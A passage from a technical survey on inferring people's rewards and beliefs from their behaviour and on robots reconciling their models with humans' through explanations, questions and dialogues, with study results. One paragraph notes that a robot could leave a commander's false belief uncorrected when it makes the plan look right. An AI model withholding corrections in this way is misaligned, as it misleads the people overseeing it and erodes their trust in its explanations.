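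$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s,a,s') \, \tilde{w}(s')$$

for every state and action. The environments differ enough if every solution has $w$ or $\tilde{w}$ equal to the same number in all states. In the warehouse this is 1,296 equations in 648 unknowns, so the condition will often hold. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the observed policies can cause large errors in the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient.

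If a task's end time and final reward are known, the way people's choices change as the end approaches can also reveal the other rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this requires actions with varied enough effects and that every state be reachable.

Two people with different discount factors can also replace two environments, but the observer must know the factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where they are unknown. In a toy domain with only two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tested had a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of those functions generalized poorly to new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true combination of discount factors remained possible in all the domains the researchers designed, including this one.

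A robot could get its second environment by rearranging the warehouse or drawing a different one, but the employee's beliefs about the environment have to change. If the robot's owner puts grip tape on the slippery cells and the employee doesn't notice, her judgements stay the same and the robot learns nothing about her rewards.

### When the person's beliefs are unknown too

These results cover unknown rewards, but they all require known transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues' formula works for any $T$, whether or not it is correct. So whatever transition probabilities the employee believes in, some reward function makes her behaviour sensible. Unless the robot restricts the rewards it considers, her behaviour in one environment can't rule out any belief about dynamics.

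Two later works also take the person's beliefs as known. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, two of three states look the same to the observer, but she knows how likely each one is. Her comparisons then identify the rewards up to a constant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes what ambiguity remains in feedback when the observer's belief model is fully known, and when none remains. Both show what a robot could learn once it knew the person's beliefs, but finding out those beliefs is the difficult part here.

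If the robot guesses the human's beliefs slightly wrong, almost any standard method can infer rewards with the wrong optimal policies, as Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even small errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor need not lead to similar policies, as they had presumed in 2022 that they would. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank all policies the same way. However small the error, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for every reward function. At a distance of 0.5, the inferred rewards are almost unrelated to the true ones.

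The slippery shortcut shows where this comes from. Suppose Ben believes that $p$ is 0.10, but the robot assumes that he believes 0.11. The robot knows that he expects to lose 10, so it infers a penalty of about 91 instead of 100. That is a small error. But suppose the robot can also consider rewards for crossing safely. It could add 890 to the reward for slipping and subtract 110 from the reward for not slipping. At a probability of 0.11, these changes cancel out:

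$$0.11 \times 890 - 0.89 \times 110 = 0$$

The robot has no evidence against this strange reward function. At Ben's probability of 0.10, the same changes make the shortcut look 10 units worse, and doubling the changes makes it look 20 units worse.

The theorems therefore describe a worst case. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the worst case, if the true rewards satisfy the restriction. Some mistakes are harmless. If the robot knows the dynamics and the discount factor but is wrong about how noisy someone's choices are, it still infers rewards that rank all policies correctly.

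*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) limits how far errors in a learner's dynamics model can distort the rewards it infers from people's preferences. This problem differs from Asha's and Ben's because the learner, rather than the person, has the wrong dynamics model.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give a more typical picture than a worst case. They simulated people with various biases, including an illusion of control, which replaces each probability by a power of it:

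$$P_n(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{T(s,a,s')^n}{\sum_{s''} T(s,a,s'')^n}$$

With $n = 2$, a person who should put the probability of a slip at 0.25 puts it at 0.1. In random tasks with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, an observer who mistook such biases for random noise could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one who assumed noise.

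Most of the biases could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would, as long as the observer modelled them correctly. For example, a driver behind a slower car who plans well behaves the same whether or not she likes high speeds, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes them. For the warehouse robot, this suggests that describing false beliefs with one or two numbers may be a good compromise. It would rule out most of the strange combinations, but only if people's mistakes have the assumed form.

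### Beliefs, rewards and reasoning

A person's reasoning can also be unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Someone who always takes the direct route may therefore want fast deliveries and plan well, or want slow deliveries and plan as badly as possible.

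Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the right account of her behaviour by choosing the simplest one. Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour the same and makes the description hardly any longer. Another very simple account is that she wants nothing and her planner just outputs what she does. They argue that a realistic account, with all of a person's particular biases, is more complicated. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a strange planner can fit her behaviour there too.

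Milder versions of this problem matter for explanation, even though the reversed account of an employee is implausible. The employee in the earlier example agreed with the robot about every number but rejected the 20-move detour because she thought only 12 moves ahead. She needs to hear about a consequence she did not look far enough ahead to see. A colleague who also rejects the detour, but because he thinks inspections are worthless, needs a fact about the rewards instead.

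A message about the rewards would satisfy him and not her. It can serve as another experiment if the robot assumes that people who accept a fact reason from it in a fairly normal way. Without that assumption, the theorem applies here too, because reactions to messages are also behaviour, and for any pattern of reactions there is a planner that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Observation alone can't supply them, but people evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

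### Predicting reactions without explaining them

The robot doesn't always need to know why a person objects. Economists similarly choose whether to infer people's preferences, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A structural model estimates these preferences and uses them to predict how people would react to a policy, which is useful when the policy has no precedent. For example, Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, so past data are little help in predicting the effect of a large tax cut. A reduced-form model summarizes behaviour without inferring preferences, but it can still predict the effect of a policy that has varied enough in the past.

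The 2019 labelling model is a reduced-form model, with messages in place of taxes. Researchers vary the messages and record the reactions. Suppose 70% of observers are like Asha and 30% are like Ben. The classifier will learn that the message about the slip probability satisfies 70% of people, the message about the penalty satisfies 30%, and both together satisfy everyone. This is enough to choose an explanation, although the classifier contains no estimate of anyone's $p$ or $L$. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not an obstacle, because the classifier doesn't separate rewards from reasoning.

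The method fails when a message has no precedent. If the robot gets better tyres and the slip probability drops to 0.05, nobody has yet reacted to being told that. A robot that knew Asha's and Ben's beliefs could work out that the message would satisfy Asha, but that Ben would still expect to lose 5.

### A trial with 211 people

In theory, people's false beliefs about dynamics distort their feedback, and researchers had mostly assumed that this also happens in practice. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested the assumption in a randomized trial with 211 participants, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

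Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who must cross a grid with holes in it to reach a cookie. On stable ground, the best route is fairly direct and passes close to the holes. On slippery ground, it keeps to the edge of the map. To compute the slippery routes, the researchers assumed that Elfie slips towards a hole with probability 1/3 on any tile next to one. The reward is −100 for falling in and −1 for each move, so a long detour is easily worth it.

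The trial had two stages. In the first, participants saw maps with either grass or ice, chosen at random. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on one away from them, and they drew some routes of their own. In the second, half of them read that the ground was stable and that the edges were completely safe. The other half read that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the drop. They then rated the risk again and gave three types of feedback in random order:

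- They chose between two routes.
- They corrected a route by dragging its points.
- They placed obstacles on a route, which forced Elfie to plan again from there.

Each type had five scored rounds. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan, so participants couldn't learn about the ground by watching. The researchers scored how closely each person's feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground, as opposed to those for stable ground. They then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the instructions into a part that goes through the rated risk and a part that doesn't. The table shows the effect of reading that the ground was stable, in standard deviations:

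| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rated risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in feedback through rated risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Change in feedback by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

Averaged over grass and ice, the effect through rated risk was −0.46 (confidence interval −0.65 to −0.28). The effect didn't differ significantly between the three types of feedback or between grass and ice. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that a designer can't avoid the problem by switching feedback types, for example from preferences to corrections. The results support this, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the effects are equal.

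The trial is strong evidence that what people read about the ground changed their feedback, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. It is weaker evidence about how much of that change went through people's beliefs, because the ratings were not randomized. A cautious person might both rate the risk higher and prefer long routes. The researchers adjusted for the ratings and routes from the first stage, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

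On these figures, the rated risk accounts for about 55% of the instructions' effect on grass and 33% on ice. The rest could have several causes. One five-point question measures belief only roughly, so some of the effect may have gone through beliefs that weren't measured. The instructions began with "Relax" or "BE CAREFUL!", which some people may have taken as a hint about what to do. The warning may also have made a fall seem worse, not just more likely. Participants rated only the likelihood of a fall, so the trial can't separate these two effects, just as the robot can't tell Asha from Ben.

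This suggests that a message can affect people's reactions in ways that a model of their beliefs leaves out. A robot that predicted reactions only from how much a message changed the slip probability people believed might have predicted half the effect or less. A labelling model trained on reactions to the same messages could learn the whole effect.

The sample was narrow. About 97% of participants had a connection to Arizona State University, 81% were undergraduates and the average age was 20. The beliefs were also unusually clear-cut, because the text described the ground as either completely safe or very dangerous. Employees' misconceptions about a robot are probably subtler, and employees can watch what the robot does.

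### States that nobody has judged

Unlimited data about some states may reveal nothing about others. Cao and colleagues note that if a person can never reach a state, observers learn nothing about her actions there and can't identify the state's reward. For someone who only watches the robot, the same applies to any state she never sees. A 20-step trip passes through at most 21 of the warehouse's 324 states, and repeating it adds no new ones.

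The missing states may be the ones needed to tell observers' beliefs apart. Suppose one employee thinks there is a gap in the racks to the left of the robot's route, and another thinks there is a gap to the right. Both mark the same steps as wasteful. The robot needs to tell them about different racks, but it never drives up to either one. The 2019 method avoids this problem if observers have already reacted to a message about each rack, because it can learn from their reactions which messages help. A method that infers beliefs from judgements of the robot's usual trips lacks this evidence.

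The robot could instead draw routes on a map, as in the Elfie trial, and ask which one the employee expected. This covers places the robot would never visit, but there are very many possible routes. Simplifying assumptions reduce the number. For example, if the robot assumes that she has one slip probability in mind for all grey cells, it can apply her judgement about one cell to all the others. But it will then fail to recognise when an employee thinks that only the cells by the door are slippery.

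Drawing a route through a gap in the racks may also suggest to her that the gap exists.

### Beliefs that change during measurement

When a person watches the robot, both the person and the robot gain evidence. Suppose Asha's initial belief about the slip probability is roughly equivalent to having seen 5 slips in 10 crossings. She then watches the robot cross ten times and slip once, which brings her effective total to 6 slips in 20 crossings. Her estimate is now 0.3 and her expected loss is 6. Once she has watched 40 crossings in total, with 4 slips, her estimate is $9/50 = 0.18$, her expected loss is 3.6, and she accepts the shortcut without receiving a message.

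A robot that treats all her answers as coming from one fixed belief will settle on an average, perhaps a loss of 7 or 8, that doesn't match what she believed at the start or at the end. Ben doesn't change his mind about the slip probability, because the slips are as rare as he expected. The robot can therefore tell the two of them apart by watching them, but only if it records when they gave each answer.

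Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model this kind of learning directly. A person steering a robot has an internal model $\theta$, which might describe how strongly the robot responds to commands. It changes as she watches the results:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f(\theta^0, x^{0:t+1}, u^{0:t})$$

Here $x$ is the states she has seen and $u$ is her actions. A neural network represents $f$, and the researchers train it to make her actions as likely as possible, assuming that each action is nearly optimal given what she believes at that moment. They approximate the robot's motion by linear equations and her rewards by quadratic ones to make the calculation feasible.

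In simulations, the network's estimates of $\theta$ became more accurate as it learned to predict people's actions. Some simulated learners adjusted their beliefs after every observation, and others ignored small surprises. Real observers may do the same, so a robot can't assume that showing them a slip has changed their minds.

Tian and colleagues then trained the network on 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm by hand gestures. The arm drifted in one direction, which the users had to discover. The robot used the trained network to teach 10 other people. It exaggerated the drift at first so that they would notice it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal than when they learned without help (p = 0.001).

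The researchers couldn't observe what users believed, so they used the quality of the commands as a proxy, but someone can get better at steering without forming a more accurate picture of the robot. Tian and colleagues also warn that if a user is short-sighted, the network will infer beliefs that compensate for it. After being taught, users didn't report controlling the robot better (p = 0.689) or understanding it better (p = 0.299). A robot that relied on these ratings would have concluded that the teaching had failed, though each attempt lasted only about a minute, which may be too short for people to notice a difference.

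Hiding the outcomes, as Shaheen and colleagues did, removes only one cause of change. On the icy maps, people's feedback was 0.17 standard deviations more cautious in the first game than in the third (p = 0.009), although they had seen no outcomes in between. They may have become bolder or tired. Asking questions can also change what people believe. An employee who has never thought about the robot slipping may start to worry when it asks how often she expects it to slip. Researchers can avoid this by asking each person only once and comparing groups, but then they have to assume that the groups started with similar beliefs.

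### Which data are enough to choose an explanation

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares kinds of data by what each leaves ambiguous even in unlimited amounts. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the data are for. The table applies this test to choosing an explanation, assuming that people answer honestly and that only messages change their beliefs.

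| Data | What they identify | What they leave open | Enough to choose an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the robot's steps, without messages | Which of the steps shown puzzle her | The reason, and her reaction to any message | No, but they show when she needs one |
| Labels after varied messages | How people like her react to those messages | Their beliefs, new messages and new layouts | Yes, for those messages and similar people |
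| Ratings or comparisons of trips, with beliefs and rewards both unknown | Combinations such as $pL$ | The separate values | Only if the same messages work for every model that fits |
| Her commands to the robot in many tasks with known rewards | The dynamics she acts on, if the tasks vary enough | Whether she believes them or plans with a simplification | Often, for messages about dynamics |
| Her choices in two sufficiently different environments, with known beliefs and discounting | Her rewards, up to a constant | Rewards in states she can't reach | Yes, but the robot rarely knows her beliefs |
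| Her estimate of how likely an outcome is | One believed probability | The penalty she has in mind | Only if the robot knows her rewards |
| Her reaction to a message that she understands and believes | Which of the beliefs that predict different reactions she holds | Beliefs that predict the same reaction | Often, and the message may already have been enough |

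## Asking the human during the explanation

The 2019 labelling method needs reactions from earlier observers who had much the same model of the robot as the person now receiving the explanation. The first person to supervise a new robot has no earlier observers to draw on, and someone with an unusual background may have little in common with them. In these cases the robot can get the missing information from the person during the explanation. This avoids collecting data in advance but gives the person more work, and some methods require much more of it than others.

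### One explanation for sixteen possible models

A robot may know roughly where a person could be mistaken without knowing what she believes. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) represents this uncertainty by marking parts of the human's model as possible. She may or may not think an action has a certain precondition or effect, or that a fact holds at the start. With $k$ such parts there are $2^k$ complete models, and the method assumes one of them is hers.

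In their example, a rescue robot in a damaged building has to get from point P1 to point P5 and collect data there. A commander outside has an old map. The robot is unsure whether she thinks that:

- the path from P1 to P9 is clear
- the path from P4 to P5 is clear
- the robot can use its hands
- the robot needs its hands to clear rubble

She could therefore have any of $2^4 = 16$ models. The robot looks for a conformant explanation, a single set of messages that makes its plan optimal in all sixteen. If it worked out a separate explanation for each model, it wouldn't know which one to give.

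The explanation it finds has three messages: the robot can't use its hands, clearing rubble requires hands, and the path from P1 to P9 is blocked. The first two rule out any route on which the robot would have to clear rubble. After giving all three, the robot still doesn't know what the commander believes about the path from P4 to P5, but it doesn't need to mention that path because the plan is optimal either way.

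A robot could also settle for an explanation that will probably work. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it succeeds, so a conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. Suppose the robot is 90% sure the commander knows that clearing rubble requires hands. If it doesn't tell her this, and the explanation works only if she already knows it, the explanation's robustness is 0.9.

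### Testing two models instead of sixteen

Checking a candidate explanation against sixteen models would normally mean solving sixteen planning problems, but Sreedharan and colleagues show that two models are enough. In the most permissive model, every uncertain part is set to make the task as easy as possible: both paths are clear, the robot can use its hands, and it can clear rubble without them. In the least permissive model, both paths are blocked, the robot can't use its hands, and clearing rubble requires them.

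The robot's plan is optimal in all sixteen models if it is optimal in the most permissive one and executable in the least permissive one. A plan that is executable in the least permissive model is executable in all of them. Any plan that is executable in one of the sixteen is also executable in the most permissive model at the same cost, so if no plan has a lower cost than the robot's in that model, none does in the others. This argument depends on preconditions only requiring facts to be true, so that an additional true fact never prevents an action.

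Only the optimality check involves solving a planning problem. To check that the plan is executable, the robot goes through it step by step. When it considers a message, it updates the two extreme models without listing the others. With two possible models, this search took about as long as separate searches for each model (11 seconds). With sixteen, it took 292 seconds, while separate searches took 936.

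The same method can produce one explanation for several people. The robot treats a belief as certain if they all hold it and as possible if only some do. The explanation may be longer than the group needs, because it also has to work for models that nobody in the group has. For example, if one person is wrong only about a path and another only about the robot's hands, the explanation also has to work for someone who is wrong about both.

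A robot that knew nothing about a person could mark every part of her model as possible. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati doubt that this would produce concise explanations.

### Questions that shorten the explanation

A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, as when it tells the commander that clearing rubble requires hands. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that unnecessary messages annoy people and reduce their trust. In Soni and colleagues' user study, people did better with messages chosen for their type than with conformant ones.

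The robot can avoid some of these messages by asking first. A conditional explanation is a plan for a conversation in which the robot either asks about a belief or gives a message, depending on what it has learned so far. For example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed. If she does, the robot's plan is already optimal in every model she could still have, so it doesn't need to say anything more. If she doesn't, it gives the full explanation.

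A standard search would see no benefit in this question. It adds the costs of the two branches, so a question that leads to either no messages or three has a cost of $0 + 3 = 3$, the same as giving the explanation at once. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the more expensive branch:

$$\min(h_1, h_2) + \gamma \max(h_1, h_2)$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the estimated costs after each answer, and $\gamma$ is a search parameter unrelated to the discount factor of an MDP. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.4$, which gives the question a cost of 1.2. The formula leaves out the probability of each answer and the effort of answering. If only one commander in ten knows about the collapse, asking saves 0.3 messages on average but adds a question every time.

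The wording also reveals the fact being asked about. A commander who is asked "are you aware that the path has collapsed?" learns that it has, even if she answers no. The method assumes that questions don't change her beliefs, so the robot would do better to ask whether she thinks the path is clear.

A quicker version guesses what the person believes until it finds an explanation that would work, then checks all its guesses with her. If some are wrong, it continues searching with her answers. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three methods on 15 problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. They made each human model by deleting five random parts of the robot's, and a program answered the questions from that model. The averages over the 15 problems are:

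| Method | Questions | Messages | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 0 | 3.7 | 69 |
| Conditional | 1.7 | 3.3 | 113 |
| Guessing, then checking (first explanation found) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 17 |

The conditional explanation was shorter than the conformant one in seven problems, by one message each time. On average, the robot asked 1.7 questions to save about half a message. That is worthwhile only if answering a question is much easier than reading an unnecessary message, which a simulation can't show. The counts may not be fully reliable, because in two Rover problems the conditional explanation was shorter although the robot asked nothing. This should be impossible if the conformant search had found the shortest explanation.

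Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could be accused of lying by omission if it asks questions to find out how little it needs to say. When a commander's false belief makes the plan look right, the robot has no reason to correct it.

Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, use questions to find the human's model itself. The robot prepares the questions in advance. According to *On Model Reconciliation*, each question presents a starting state, a goal and a plan, and the person answers yes or no. Telling sixteen models apart this way can take four or more questions. With a conditional explanation, the robot can stop sooner because it only has to settle whether one plan looks right to the person. Knowing the whole model is more useful if the robot must explain many later decisions to the same person.

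### A dialogue that starts with no human model

In the dialogue that Dung and Son describe in *On Model Reconciliation*, the robot doesn't even need a list of possible models. It makes a proposal, which consists of its plan and a set of facts to add to the human's model or remove from it. The first proposal contains only the plan. The human can respond in four ways:

- She accepts, because the plan is optimal in her updated model.
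- She rejects some corrections as redundant, because her model already agrees with them.
- She replies that the plan can't be carried out, and names the step that fails and the condition it lacks.
- She offers a plan that is cheaper in her updated model.

The robot uses each of the human's responses to generate new proposals and tries the shortest first. If she thinks a step fails because of a condition that the robot's model doesn't require, the robot proposes removing that condition. If both models require it, she must be missing an effect of an earlier action or a fact about the starting state. If she offers a better plan, the robot looks for the reason that plan would fail in the robot's own model.

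In one dialogue about two blocks, block $a$ is on block $b$, and the goal is to have $b$ on $a$. The robot plans to lift $a$ off $b$, put $a$ down, pick up $b$ and stack $b$ on $a$. The human's model lacks three preconditions: the robot must be holding a block to stack it, a block must be clear before the robot can pick it up, and the robot can lift one block off another only if the first is on the second.

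She says the robot could stack $b$ on $a$. The robot replies that it would have to be holding $b$. She then suggests picking up $b$ and stacking it, and the robot replies that $b$ has to be clear. Her best plan now has four actions, the same number as the robot's, so she agrees.

She still believes that the robot can lift a block off another block that it isn't on. The robot couldn't tell this from the dialogue, because the mistake didn't make any shorter plan possible. It would in a task where $a$ is on $b$, $b$ is on $c$, and the goal is to have $c$ on $b$. There she would suggest a four-action plan that starts by lifting $a$ off $c$, while the robot needs six actions. The robot could discover and correct the mistake only after she suggested such a plan. A supervisor's agreement with one decision is therefore poor evidence that she will understand the next.

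### What the dialogue assumes

The dialogue can't go on forever, because there are finitely many facts to add or remove and the robot keeps track of its proposals. Dung and Son sketch an argument that the dialogue ends in agreement on a smallest possible explanation. They assume that the robot and the human describe the task with the same predicates, the basic terms for facts such as one block being on another. They also assume that both are truthful, that communication is perfect and that the human's model is an approximation of the robot's.

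The argument also depends on the human planning without mistakes. If she overlooks an effect and says that a step will fail, the robot will try to correct a belief she doesn't have.

Dung and Son tested the dialogue on 12 problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. They changed the human's model in six ways, for example by removing a precondition from every action or altering the starting state. The dialogues took 1 to 7 rounds, and the explanations contained 2 to 41 changes. The results matched those of earlier systems that knew the human's model from the start, so the dialogue can replace that knowledge when the assumptions hold.

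In these tests, a second program played the human. A person in that role would have to check plans of up to 24 actions, find better ones if they exist and say exactly which condition is missing. Even with programs in both roles, one BlocksWorld dialogue took 4,124 seconds, 4,120 of them spent on planning.

### Explaining through argument

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lets the human ask most of the questions. She starts by asking about a decision, and the robot answers with a set of facts that imply it. She can then question one of those facts or argue against it, and the robot can support the fact or make a counterargument. The conversation ends when she has no more questions or objections. The goal is for her to understand the decision from the robot's point of view, even if she disagrees with it.

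The paper proves that every dialogue ends and that every finished dialogue succeeds. The proof of success assumes that the human adopts the robot's facts and drops any belief that contradicts them. In the paper's worked example, the human makes a final objection that the robot can't answer, and the dialogue still counts as a success. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the robot has provided enough facts to derive its decision, not that the human understands it.

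In a user study, 97 people tried to find out why a household robot was offline. Forty-nine read a single explanation based on what they already knew, and 48 could choose follow-up questions from a list of four. The people who could ask questions averaged 2.60 correct answers on a four-question quiz, compared with 0.30 for the others. They were also more satisfied, at 3.57 out of 5 compared with 2.94.

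The gap on the quiz is very large, but people who read the single explanation scored below 1, the average that guessing would have produced, perhaps because wrong answers such as a loose cable sounded plausible. The quiz covered four separate problems, including an expired licence and an outdated app, and an explanation meant to be short may leave some of them out. The study is good evidence that people learn more when they can ask for more information. To find out whether conversation itself helps, researchers would have to compare it with a single message containing the same facts.

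### Estimating beliefs from arguments

The robot can also use a conversation to estimate the probability of each model the person might have. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) shows how to use such probabilities in an explanation, but it assumes the agent already has them and leaves learning them to future work. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a method that estimates these probabilities from arguments.

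Persona starts by giving every possible model the same probability. When either side makes an argument $A$, it uses the probability $p(A)$ that the person assigns to the argument to update each model $m$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p(A) \, \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)} & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } m \\[2ex] \left(1 - p(A)\right) \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{1 - P_{\text{old}}(A)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

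$P_{\text{old}}(A)$ is the total probability of the models in which the argument holds. Tang and colleagues give an example with eight models. The agent makes an argument that holds in two of them, and the person gives it a probability of 0.67. The person then makes an argument that holds in two other models and gives it a probability of 0.9.

| Probability of each model | At the start | After the agent's argument | After the person's argument |
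|---|---|---|---|
| Two models in which the agent's argument holds | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.038 |
| Two models in which the person's argument holds | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| Four models in which neither holds | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

Each update sets the total probability of the models that fit the latest argument to $p(A)$, whatever it was before. If the human then repeats the rating, nothing changes, so Persona avoids the double counting in Soni and colleagues' formula. But a single careless rating can also erase what the agent learned from earlier ones.

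People's stated confidence may not match the probability they act on, so Persona converts one into the other with two parameters, $s$ and $r$, that it fits to each person. For a stated confidence $\sigma$ above $s$, the conversion is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{\sigma - s}{1 - s} \right)^{1/r}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1.5$, a stated confidence of 0.6 becomes the probability of 0.67 in the example.

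Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people to discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event, and kept the data from 184. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument, picked one of three counterarguments and ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona used the early rounds to fit each participant's parameters and then predicted their later rankings.

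Persona predicted the rankings better than two older methods in every round tested (p ≤ 0.006). The benefit of converting confidence is less certain. When Persona was compared with the same update without the conversion, the p-values for rounds two to five were 0.047, 0.003, 0.047 and 0.426. These tests were one-sided, and only the 0.003 result would remain significant in a two-sided test. Persona was also no better than the simpler version at estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments (p = 0.569).

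To fit the parameters, Persona has to ask people to rank four models by how plausible they find them, which is much of what it is trying to infer. A robot with thousands of possible models couldn't ask for such a ranking. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) proposed the same update for explaining plans but, like the 2025 paper, tested it in a discussion of a decision. The 2025 paper leaves the update's use in planning to future work.

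### Predicting the difference with a language model

A robot can learn a good deal about a person's model from the questions she asks. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe a method in which she asks why the robot didn't follow some other plan, and the robot assumes she simply doesn't know certain facts. It then looks for the smallest set of those facts that shows her plan would fail. If the warehouse employee asks why the robot doesn't drive straight to the chute, it tells her about the rack in the way. The same answer works if she has a false belief about the rack. But if false beliefs make the robot's own plan look impossible to her, she has to ask about the steps that seem wrong.

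Besch and colleagues use a language model to interpret questions in ordinary words. Their wheelchair-mounted arm expects a question of the form "why can't you do this with that object?" and searches its records in a fixed order:

1. If the object is of a kind the robot doesn't know, it says so.
2. If the action is in fact possible, it tells the user that there is no problem.
3. If it hasn't located the object in the current scene, it says so.
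4. If the action has an unmet precondition, it names it. Otherwise, it says that it hasn't been trained for the action.

The robot infers from the user's question that she expects the action to work, and looks for the fact that prevents it from working. It does this without building a full model of her. She can then object, for example by saying that a drawer is closed when the robot thinks it is open.

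Besch and colleagues tested the parts of this system on 40 situations, with three runs of each. It was correct in all runs about objects it hadn't located, in 78.79% of those about unmet preconditions, and in 78.12% of those in which it had to suggest a way to recover. Many errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. With a dictionary of such names, accuracy on preconditions rose to 92.42%. Only 11 situations tested preconditions, so this was an improvement of four or five correct answers out of 33.

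One author and the system's own language model each graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely, but neither grader is independent. A model that saw the camera image and the question but not the robot's records did considerably worse. The researchers haven't yet tested the system with users, and it explains only why the robot can't do something now. Model reconciliation usually explains why one plan is better than another, which the researchers list as future work.

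### When nobody knows who will read the explanation

A system can ask questions during an explanation only if someone is available to answer them. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, consider a worker who leaves a report for whoever takes over an unfinished task. They argue that a system can't reconcile its model with the next worker's because her beliefs are unavailable in principle. Her identity may not be known yet, what she knows is unknown, and she can't answer questions before the report must be written.

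The system instead reconciles the computer's log of the task with the outgoing worker's notes. It records whether each fact comes from one account or both, flags contradictions, and drops facts that later events have made out of date. A language model then writes the report.

They tested this on 13 unfinished sessions of a game in which a player looks after five patients. They estimated that reports from both accounts would save the next player more searching than either account alone. These reports also contained much less misinformation than those of a language model that received both accounts directly. But nobody continued the game from these reports to check the estimated savings.

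The argument is convincing for one particular successor, but a designer may know what kind of person she will be. A hospital could train a labelling model on reactions from nurses on the same ward, or write a conformant explanation for the beliefs such nurses are likely to have. The less the hospital knows about the next worker, the closer a conformant explanation gets to a complete list of facts. It then makes sense to select facts by usefulness, as Bishop and colleagues do.

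### Comparison with learned labelling

| Method | What the robot needs beforehand | What the person has to do | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned labelling | Reactions of similar people to varied messages | Read the messages | None |
| Conformant explanation | A set of possible models that includes hers | Read the messages, some of them unnecessary | The plan is optimal in every model in the set |
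| Conditional explanation | The same set | Answer questions about single beliefs | The plan is optimal in every model that fits her answers |
| Dung and Son's dialogue | Shared predicates | Check plans, name faults and offer better plans | Agreement on a smallest explanation |
| Argument-based dialogue | A shared logical language | Ask questions and object | The robot provides facts that imply its decision |
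| Persona | A set of candidate models | Rate arguments and rank models | None |
| Besch and colleagues' system | Records in readable terms | Ask why an action isn't possible | None |

Learned labelling moves the work from the user to earlier observers, which is worthwhile when many similar people will supervise the same robot. Asking is better when there is only one user, or when the layout changes so often that old labels stop being useful.

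The guarantees in the table are less of an advantage than they seem, because they apply only to someone who accepts every fact and, where plans are involved, works out the best one without mistakes. Sreedharan and colleagues' labelling method has no guarantee, but it doesn't rely on either assumption. A designer could use labels to choose the first messages, then have the robot ask questions to deal with whatever still puzzles the person.

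### From deterministic plans to MDPs

The work on conformant and conditional explanations, and on Dung and Son's dialogue, is about deterministic planning. It doesn't show that its results hold for MDPs, and the test with two extreme models doesn't carry over directly to MDPs.

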